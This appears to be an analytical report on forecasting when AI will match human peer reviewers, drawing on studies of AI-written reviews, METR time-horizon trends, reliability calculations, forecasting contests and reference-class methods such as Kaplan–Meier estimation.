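Respondents rated AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine criteria, and 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, against 20.2% who did not. But only 12 of the responses about AI reviews came from area chairs, who handle the decisions. In written comments, the most frequent complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. The survey is good evidence that many people found the reviews helpful, but little evidence about whether the AI could choose which papers to accept.

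Judges in preference tests can also favor reviews for the wrong reasons. In the padding experiment described earlier, adding useless text raised a review's rating, and AI reviews tend to be long. For ICLR 2026 papers, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* measured an average of 3,447 words for GPT-5 reviews and 454 for human reviews. A judge who hasn't studied the paper may also not notice that a confident criticism is false.

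### Rating each criticism

Experts who know a paper can check each criticism in a review separately, so that the review gets no credit for its length or tone. Kim and colleagues did this in their May 2026 study of Nature-family papers.

The study used 82 papers, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*, for which the journals had published the referees' reports and the authors had posted the original manuscript, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the referees. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each wrote up to five criticisms per paper. They could open supplementary files, run code and search the web, but not the publisher's sites, where they might have found the human reviews.

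Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own fields. A scientist first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated significance only if the criticism was correct, and evidence only if it also had at least some significance. A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it was correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

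| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in fully positive criticisms is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the other two models' leads are not. All three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the best human did.

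These figures are the shares of each reviewer's criticisms that were good, and they are affected by the AI reviewers' limit of five criticisms. The limit made the AI reviewers choose their most important points, whereas human reviewers listed whatever they noticed, including minor points, and averaged 8.8 each. The scientists gave a fully positive rating 544 times to the best humans' criticisms and 259 times to GPT-5.2's. A paper's authors would therefore have received about twice as many good criticisms from the best human as from GPT-5.2, even though a smaller share of the human's criticisms were good.

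The AI might have done just as well if it had been allowed more criticisms. In a later automated test, Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms per paper to 15. It wrote about twice as many, and the share rated fully positive stayed at around 95%.

The ratings are themselves expert judgements, so they are noisy. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time, but on its significance only 59.9% of the time. GPT-5.2's advantage depends heavily on the significance ratings, so it is less certain than its disadvantage in correctness.

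Kim and colleagues also compared criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs of criticisms, against 3% for two humans. Some of this gap arises because the AI reviewers listed fewer criticisms. Two shared points make up 2 of 16 pairs when each reviewer lists four points, but 2 of 81 when each lists nine. Still, 21% means three or four matching pairs between two AI lists of about four criticisms, so much of what one AI reviewer wrote also appeared in another's review. Only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms appeared in another human's review.

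AI reviewers tend to notice the same things, which is a serious problem for a journal that wants to replace three referees with three AI reviewers. Averaging their reviews reduces noise only to the extent that their errors are independent. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83.0% of the things that the humans criticised, but made only 46.3% of the humans' criticisms. Replacing one referee with an AI would lose little variety, because an AI reviewer covered 27.1% of a human's criticisms and another human covered 25.8%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 81.8% of those were correct.

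Kim and colleagues used the scientists' comments to identify 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common was ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper had not released enough material for others to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who rated this objection called it irrelevant because CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to share it. The scientists also described excessive demands and complaints that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote that an air pollution study had failed to correct a known bias in its climate models, although the manuscript included an equation for that correction.

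The scientists also noted strengths, particularly in tedious work. One was impressed that GPT-5.2 had checked a paper's equations against its code, and said they rarely do this themselves because it takes so long.

Repeating such a study for every new model would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, in which an AI judge applies the same criteria. Newer models did no better on it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5 out of 100, compared with 50.9 for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 41.4, compared with 47.4 for GPT-5.2. It is hard to tell from these scores how far the models are from human ability, because half of the score depends on repeating the good points that human reviewers made, and humans rarely repeat each other's points either.

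A test of a later model suggests that incorrect criticism is still a problem. *PaperCritic* (November 2026) compares AI reviews of papers' soundness with high-quality reference reviews. Leading models, including Claude Opus 5, found most of the problems in the reference reviews but added claims that the evidence did not support. A much smaller model trained for the task beat Opus 5 by 6.0 points on the combined score. The grader was again an AI, GPT-5.4.

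### Finding planted errors

Planting errors in a paper gives the test a known right answer, which avoids much of the disagreement between experts. The most recent models have done very well on such tests. According to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave 15 models the papers from a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers read three reports of clinical trials with planted errors. The human reviewers had found 27% of the errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest model found more than half. The models might have seen the old papers or discussions of them in training, but the best results were higher, up to 99%, on 58 trials published in 2026.

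The real gap is probably smaller than the difference between 27% and 96%. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, so many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison a little unfair for this reason, since a model keeps checking after it finds a serious error. The models could also draw on standards for clinical trials that didn't exist in 2008. Even so, the gap is large, and the best models now probably find more errors of this type than a typical referee would in ordinary reviewing. As in Litvak's test, though, the detection rate doesn't measure how many false alarms there were.

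AI reviewers also find some kinds of error more easily than others. Biswas and colleagues used an AI to plant 783 errors in papers from AAAI-25 and tested the AAAI-26 system on them. It found 63.9%, compared with 42.9% for a simple prompt. The system found 76.4% of errors of correctness, such as faulty mathematics, but only 44.8% of errors in how a paper described its own significance. The stage that examined significance had caught 53.3% of those errors, but the system left some of them out of its final review. No human reviewers took this test, so it can't show that AI reviewers match them.

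Tests that use planted errors also cover only part of a referee's job, because they cannot measure how well a reviewer judges which of several sound papers is the most original or important.

### Which standards AI has met

| Human standard | Has AI met it? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding planted errors in medical trials | Very likely | Old human baseline, unknown false alarms |
| Share of criticisms that are fully positive | Yes, against the best human on each paper | Limit of five criticisms |
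| Writing reviews that editors prefer | Probably | Ten pairs of reviews |
| Ranking papers as well as another expert | Probably, in social science | 45 papers |
| Avoiding incorrect criticisms | Not against the best human | Models from 2025 |
| Providing the variety of a human panel | No | Models from 2025 |
| Choosing papers for a selective venue | No | Few tests, adjustable threshold |

AI has done best at tasks that need patience and wide knowledge, and worst at those that need restraint or a sense of what matters in a particular field. Some of the negative results may already be out of date. Kim and colleagues generated their AI reviews in December 2025, and one or two generations of models could close a gap of six percentage points in correctness. The overlap between AI reviewers may last longer, because better models could agree on more of the same points.

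This means AI has probably already matched human reviewers at some tasks. Anyone who predicts that AI will first match typical referees at finding methodological errors in, say, 2030 needs to explain why the 2026 results don't count. Forecasters have much less basis for dating parity at choosing papers, because agreement with human decisions is a weak test and nobody has found a good substitute.

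The parity question drafted in the previous section also remains open. It is about machine-learning papers, and answering it requires results from human reviewers on far more papers than the three in the medical comparison.

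## Extending capability trends to judgement tasks

Forecasting a date requires an estimate of how fast AI is improving, as well as a test of how good it is now. Forecasters most often take the rate of improvement from the time horizon, a measure published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR calculates it almost entirely from software tasks with checkable answers. Forecasters who use it to predict when AI could do peer review therefore assume both that the trend will continue and that it applies to judgement.

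### How METR computes a time horizon

METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to do a set of tasks and records how long each task takes them. The easiest tasks, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one of the harder tasks, speeding up a program for testing financial trades, which takes about eight hours. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, and software scores each attempt as a success or failure.

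METR next fits a logistic curve for each model, which relates its chance of success to the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented model with a horizon of four hours and b = 0.8, the curve gives:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
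|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 75% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% |
| 64 hours | 10% |

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. An AI with a four-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours.

METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Lee lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original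 estimate of the doubling time, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months.

The individual figures are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where it would fail. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to eight hours or to 20. The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. In METR's January 2026 update, 31 tasks were listed as taking people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

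### From a doubling time to a date

If the trend continues, the waiting time for any target length is:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target length / current horizon)

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, which is log₂(160 / 27) = 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At the recent pace, these doublings would take about nine months and reach 160 hours in August 2027. With the older doubling time of seven months, they would take 18 months and reach it in May 2028.

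The forecast is not very sensitive to errors in the starting point. If the true horizon is a tenth of the measured one, the forecast moves back by log₂(10) = 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the recent pace. The whole interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to about 13 months of growth at that pace.

The shape of the curve matters more for distant targets, and past data can't show which shape is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to METR's results and found that they matched past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to early data and checked how well they predicted later results. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including the time horizon. Two straight trends described the data best, and the trend for reasoning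 models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) was two to three times steeper than the other. Several curves that keep accelerating also did well.

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. That slowdown has not yet appeared in METR's figures, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

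*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of AI time horizons at the end of 2026. The forecaster started from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, extended the long-run trend to somewhat under 20 hours, and raised the median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The range from the 20th to the 80th percentile was 15 to 40 hours. A month later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the forecaster decided that the forecast had been too low. That one surprising measurement was weak evidence, because METR's estimates are noisy. The November figure of 27 hours was close to the original median, although it comes from different tasks.

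### What higher reliability costs

No journal would hand its decisions to an AI that failed half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work out horizons for higher success rates in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord's constant-failure-rate model assumes that an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success then decays like a radioactive substance:

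P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

An AI that completes half of 27-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 54-hour tasks. Solving the formula for task length gives the horizon at any success rate p as h × log₂(1 / p), where h is the 50% horizon. For 99%, log₂(1 / 0.99) is 0.0145, or about 1/69, so an AI with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes.

A common estimate is that a peer review takes six hours. Getting from 23 minutes to six hours takes about four doublings, or 14 months, so the trend would reach six hours in January 2028.

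METR's measured 80% horizons suggest that requiring higher reliability shortens horizons more than Ord's model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. For o3, the 50% horizon is 1 hour 32 minutes and the 80% horizon is 20 minutes, compared with a predicted 30. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. AI models cannot do some short tasks at all, so shortening the task helps less than it would if mistakes were spread evenly over time.

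METR's logistic curve allows for this. With b set to about 0.8 to match GPT-5's two horizons, it gives more pessimistic dates. Both versions below start from 27 hours and use a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Success rate | Horizon in Ord's model | Months until six hours | Horizon on a curve like GPT-5's | Months until six hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | Already there | 4.9 hours | 1 |
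| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2 | 1.8 hours | 6 |
| 95% | 2.0 hours | 6 | 44 minutes | 11 |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 14 | 6 minutes | 21 |

The two curves are seven months apart at 99%, and neither is reliable there. To tell a 99% success rate from 97%, METR would need hundreds of attempts at sound tasks of similar length. It has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, according to its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. Even the 80% figures are doubtful. METR explains in its January 2026 note on the measure's limitations that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and the bottom separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

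### Why January 2028 is not a forecast for peer review

The calculation above treats a review as a six-hour software task that either succeeds or fails, but a review can be useful on the statistics and wrong about the literature.

The 99% target is also arbitrary. Human referees miss most planted errors, and two committees at NeurIPS disagreed on about a quarter of papers, so an AI could match human reviewers while being far less than 99% reliable. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes a similar point about software. People fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could match them without keeping a fixed success rate at every length. The post therefore compares AI with the human success rate at each length. It estimated that AI would reach human level on METR's software tasks in 2026, early or late in the year depending on how strong the human comparison group was. Readiness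 depends on how many of the AI's mistakes an editor would catch, which a success rate doesn't measure.

The time a review takes is probably a poor guide to what makes it hard. By METR's estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 passed a 50% time horizon of six hours in February 2026, and if that estimate was too high, AI models would have passed it soon afterwards. But the most common weakness that scientists found in AI reviews was ignorance of a field's norms, and an experienced researcher may need only a few seconds to see that a criticism ignores them. A longer time horizon may not fix that mistake.

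Lewis (2026) argues more generally, in *General capability*, that AI ability has no proper scale. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody can say whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as big an improvement as going from 10 hours to 20. The "exponential growth" METR finds may therefore reflect its choice of scale more than the AI's progress. A forecaster who only wants to know when AI will pass a human standard doesn't need a proper scale if they have a trend in the task itself. The problem is more serious if they use a trend from another task, because equal improvements on one task's scale may correspond to very unequal improvements on the other's.

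### METR's tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 results include a few tasks that depend on judgement, and AI did much worse on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. METR still saw progress, rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably the bar is lower than the standard for a design METR would use.

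In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which it had already used in its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Scoring these arguments is very close to what an area chair does with a referee's objections.

Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Nobody knows the right answer to most of these questions, but they think people can still judge whether an objection is good. Raters scored each critique on several points, including how central the part it attacks is to the position, how much it weakens that part, and whether its own claims are correct.

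One position is an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is mistaken because the premise only reports what someone believes. A better critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, because calling all of Dahlia's beliefs true partly means that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the better one 0.95 or more. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9 for strength and a perfect score for correctness.

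Cooper and colleagues called this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reached a conclusion without much thought. But they also found that working through the problem first didn't usually improve reasoning models' results, though more capable models tended to score higher.

Rating a short critique takes a person about 5 to 15 minutes. If METR did use this dataset, models that complete half of the software tasks that take people 27 hours still did worse than people at this much shorter task. The software trend therefore probably can't be used to predict when AI will rate critiques as well as people do.

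The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models, though. The human raters' scores count as the right answers, and one rater, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. The raters also discussed their largest disagreements, and some revised their scores. This gives a human who shares the group's outlook an advantage over a model that may be disagreeing for good reasons. Cooper and colleagues also picked out many critiques on which the best AI judges disagreed with each other, which makes the set harder for AI than a random sample would be. On the other hand, critiques written by models were mostly weak, and long ones by Cooper and colleagues were mostly strong, so a model could do well partly by recognising the style.

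These results can't yet give a rate of improvement. METR has few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

### Choosing experiments

AI is already ahead of experts on a different judgement task, choosing experiments in AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended research problems. The model designed each experiment and drew conclusions from it, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so better coding couldn't explain a better result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts.

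That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a 2.3-fold lead takes 3 × log₂(2.3), or 3.6 months, to build. Opus 5.5 had that lead over the best human attempts when it was released in September 2026, so models would have matched those attempts around June.

This is good evidence that AI can do some judgement tasks. Researchers often say that "taste" in choosing experiments comes only with experience, yet here a model showed more of it than the experts did. But an experiment gives results within hours or days, so a model can correct a bad choice, and its developers can train it on which choices worked. In peer review, a referee who overrates a dull paper may never learn of the mistake.

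So the results from TasteVal and METR's philosophy task don't really conflict. They suggest that the important distinction is how soon real-world feedback corrects a bad judgement. Refereeing is closer to philosophy in this respect, except for detecting errors, which is the part of refereeing AI has done best.

### Other fields and ordinary work

If horizons grew at similar rates in many fields, it would be more reasonable to expect the same of refereeing. In METR's comparison of several fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons for both software and computer use doubled every 3.6 months, computer use would trail software by 19 to 24 months.

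Nathan Witkin doubts that these comparisons add much. In a comment at Transformer, an AI news publication, he wrote that the other fields share the defects of METR's software tasks. The figures for how long tasks take humans are often guesses, and AI companies train their models heavily for these tests, so the agreement between fields could come from shared errors. The comparisons are also of limited use for forecasting peer review because mathematics and computer use both have answers that software can check.

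Witkin's *Against the METR graph* mainly criticises METR's tasks and its measurements of how long they take humans. Software scored the original tasks, which involved no other people and rarely penalised a single mistake. METR had rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test, and no model had succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. The human times came from about three people per task, many of them from METR employees' professional networks. People paid by the hour had a reason to be slow, although there were bonuses for speed. Perhaps a third of one large group of tasks had public solutions that models could have memorised.

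These are good reasons to distrust the level of the horizon, but weaker reasons to distrust its growth, since slow human testers would lengthen every model's horizon by the same factor. The 30% figure also describes models from early 2025, when horizons were about an hour. The objection about automatic scoring is the most serious one for anyone interested in refereeing, and correcting the human times would not fix it.

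Ramez Naam, an author and investor, has made the strongest case that even the growth is misleading outside tests. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, AI handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer. By this measure, the 2025 forecast AI 2027 was more than 100 times too high.

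Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist who already knows the code could be up to ten times faster. Naam also accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for a constant gap, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because success has improved much more slowly in ordinary work than in tests.

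OpenAI's own figures give a mixed answer to that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the two March figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes, and one through the October figures puts it at about 2.2 hours. That is 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's one every 3.6 months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are imprecise because each curve rests on only two points, and 80% is well outside the range they cover. Still, they suggest that both sides could be right, because AI is getting much better at sometimes completing long tasks but only slowly better at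 dependably completing short ones.

Removing human oversight requires AI to become more reliable. If capability improved faster than reliability in peer review, AI reviewers would write more impressive reviews but still be too unreliable to use without an editor. The gap between matching human reviewers and being ready to work without oversight would widen.

Staff choose which tasks to give to an AI, and they probably hand over harder ones as it improves. Its success rate on tasks of a given length would then rise more slowly than its ability. Nobody outside the companies can tell how large this effect is.

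Success rates also varied greatly by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. If success varies threefold across technical work inside one company, we can't infer much about refereeing from a single horizon for "expert work".

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting future events is a useful comparison because it resembles both refereeing and software. As in refereeing, experts disagree about the evidence, and nobody can check a forecast when it is made. But a few months later, people can compare the forecasts with what happened and see whose was closer, much as they can test whether software works.

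Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. It scores each team on the logarithm of the probability the team gave to what happened, so a 20-point lead for the professionals means they gave the true outcome a probability roughly 22% higher than the AI team did (for instance, 61% instead of 50%). The professionals had a lead of that size in spring 2025. Ben Wilson of Metaculus reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead had nearly vanished by spring 2026 and was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup that September, according to AFP. The contest is open to people and AI systems, and no AI had won it before.

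A tie between teams doesn't mean that any single bot is as good as a professional. Averaging ten forecasts cancels out some of their errors, and this may help bots more or less than people. A tie also doesn't show that bots are ready to work without human oversight, since a mix of the two teams could still beat the bots alone.

ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people selected for their excellent forecasting records. In October 2025 the institute fitted a straight line to the best models' scores and estimated that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. On Metaculus, the gap between AI and human forecasters closed about half a year before the central date, well within the interval. The two tests use different questions and different people, so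 this doesn't strictly confirm the projection, but the projected date was about right for Metaculus.

That is encouraging for trend extrapolation, but the projection had three advantages that most forecasts about refereeing lack. It used scores on the task itself rather than on software tasks, it had a fixed human standard on the same scale, and the remaining gap was small compared with the progress already recorded. Even with these advantages, the interval was two years wide.

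### What a trend for refereeing would need

No comparable series exists for peer review. The nearest is PeerReview Bench, where newer models from two companies scored no higher than their predecessors. A straight line through those scores would never reach human level, but the lack of improvement is more likely due to a fault in the test's scoring than to a halt in progress. The best models already score close to 100% on the test with planted errors in medical trials, so its scores cannot be extrapolated further.

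A useful series of evaluations would test each new generation of models on the same kind of fresh papers, against the same human standard, and would score separately how well they judge importance and how often they raise false objections. Three or four rounds would be enough to estimate roughly how fast the models are improving. At the current pace of releases, that might take a year or two, and AI could match the human standard before the trend is clear.

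For now, forecasters can extrapolate from judgement tasks that people have measured more than once. In forecasting, bots went from far behind professionals to level with them in about a year. In designing evaluations, models went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline over the same length of time. If AI improves at a similar rate at choosing papers for a selective journal, it could match human experts within a few years. But these tasks may be unrepresentative, because researchers are more likely to measure tasks on which AI is improving, and AI companies can train on forecasting questions once the outcomes are known. Corrections also come slowly in refereeing, which is a reason to put a good deal of probability on later dates too.

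## Turning past cases into an estimate

To estimate how long an institution will keep checking a machine's verdicts once the machine is good at the job, forecasters look at past cases in which machines took over a judgement from people, because test scores don't measure this. The standard method is reference-class forecasting, which uses a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a starting estimate. This set is the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, the event happened in it.

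### The inside view and the outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes two ways to predict when a project will finish. A forecaster taking the inside view considers each part of the project and what could delay it, while one taking the outside view looks at how long similar projects usually take.

Most people take the inside view, forecasting from the steps of the plan itself, and they tend to underestimate how long it will take. Each possible delay looks unlikely, but there are many of them. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of staying on schedule, the chance that they all do is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). A forecast in which AI first learns to judge novelty, then passes a trial, then wins over a publisher's board has the same weakness.

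Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed the work would take 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert to recall similar teams. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this and still guessed in the same range as everyone else. The team finished eight years later.

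Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a routine for construction projects. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects, finds the spread of their outcomes, and places the new project within that spread. The first recorded use was in 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% for surprises. Using the record of past rail projects, consultants calculated that the tram needed 40% extra for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% extra for an 80% chance. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the eventual overrun at 52% in real terms, so 25% was probably far too little.

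The wider record is mostly encouraging. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the UK, which used the method, beat its target probability of finishing projects within budget by 12%, while the US fell short by 17%. The two countries differ in other ways, so the method may not explain the whole gap. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* describes a Danish rail-signalling project that used the method but still missed its objectives.

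To forecast a date instead of a cost, a forecaster records how long each past case took, starts from the typical wait, and adjusts it for stated differences between those cases and the new one. For judgement tasks, the wait might run from an institution's first supervised use of a machine to its first use without a human check, so the method is mainly for forecasting adoption dates.

Kahneman and Tversky didn't think past cases could guide every prediction. They gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a prediction with little or no relevant record. Someone forecasting unsupervised AI peer review has slightly more to go on, but will have fewer good precedents than a tram builder has.

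### Cases that haven't finished

In an invented example, a forecaster finds five tasks that machines began doing under human supervision. Institutions stopped supervising three of them after 3, 8 and 19 years. The other two are still supervised after 10 and 60 years. Statisticians call these two cases censored, because the forecaster knows only the minimum time before supervision ends.

Using only the finished cases will nearly always make waits look too short, because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished. Here it leaves out the slowest case and gives a median wait of 8 years. Treating the censored cases as if they ended today is no better, and gives a median of 10 years.

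*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) gives the standard way to include censored cases. Whenever a case finishes, the forecaster multiplies the estimated share of cases still unfinished by (n − 1) / n, where n is the number of cases under observation just before. A censored case counts toward n until its observation ends.

| Year of the wait | What happened | Cases under observation just before | Share still supervised |
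|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Check dropped | 5 | 1 × 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 8 | Check dropped | 4 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 10 | Observation ends | 3 | 0.60 |
| 19 | Check dropped | 2 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 60 | Observation ends | 1 | 0.30 |

The median is 19 years, the point at which the share first falls to half or below. That is more than double the figure from the finished cases alone. Ignoring unfinished cases can cause a much larger error. In one of Kaplan and Meier's examples, it would have cut the estimated share surviving two years from about 13% to under 2%.

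The table also gives credences for a task that has already been supervised for some years. If an institution has supervised a machine for five years, the chance that it drops the check by year 8 is 1 − 0.60/0.80, or 25%, and by year 19 it is about 63%. After year 60, the share still supervised could be anywhere between 0 and 0.30, so the forecaster can't use these five cases to find the year by which to be 90% confident that the check will have been dropped.

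Five cases are also very few. If the check in the ten-year case ended next year, the median would fall from 19 years to 11. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects, which may be more than anyone can find for automated judgement.

The calculation also assumes that censored cases are as likely to finish later as the cases still under observation. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, warn that standard methods fail when this is untrue, for example when patients leave a drug trial because they are getting worse. Similarly, treating an institution that gave up on the machine as censored would imply that it was still as likely as the others to drop the check. It is better to keep it in the class as a case that never finishes, like the 40% of curriculum teams.

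### Adjusting the starting point

A forecaster usually knows something about the new case that the class leaves out. Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving from the class average towards the forecaster's own guess, but only as far as such guesses have earned:

adjusted estimate = class average + r × (own guess − class average)

Here r is the correlation between guesses and outcomes. If nobody has recorded it, a rough substitute is to estimate the share of pairs in which the forecaster could tell which case would come out higher, then double that share and subtract one. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If the publisher can pick the better seller in 80% of pairs, r is about 0.6, so the estimate should move 60% of the way from 4,000 to 12,000, which gives 8,800.

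Suppose a forecaster guesses four years for peer review when the class median is 19. If this forecaster could pick which of two tasks would lose its human check first only 65% of the time, r is 0.3 and the adjusted wait is 19 − 0.3 × 15, or 14.5 years. This is rough because the class figure is a median. Someone who finds 14.5 years absurdly long has to argue either that the class is wrong or that they would pick correctly much more than 65% of the time.

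Flyvbjerg and Budzier are suspicious of this last step. Nearly everyone thinks their own case is special, and an adjustment without objective evidence can bring back the optimism that the reference class was meant to remove.

### Events that have never happened

Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate even when the class contains no finished cases. If an event has happened in s of n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is (s + 1) / (n + 2). The formula assumes that, before any trials, every possible success rate is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

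After n years without a success, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1 / (n + 2) for the next year, so the estimate depends on when the counting starts. Counting from 1956, when AI research began, gives seventy years without a success, which means a chance of 1/72 for next year and 12% for the next ten years. But a forecaster could start in 2023, with GPT-4, on the grounds that no earlier system had a serious chance of reviewing a paper. Three years without a success give 1/5 for next year and 71% for the next ten. Both starting years are defensible, and the rule provides no basis for choosing between them.

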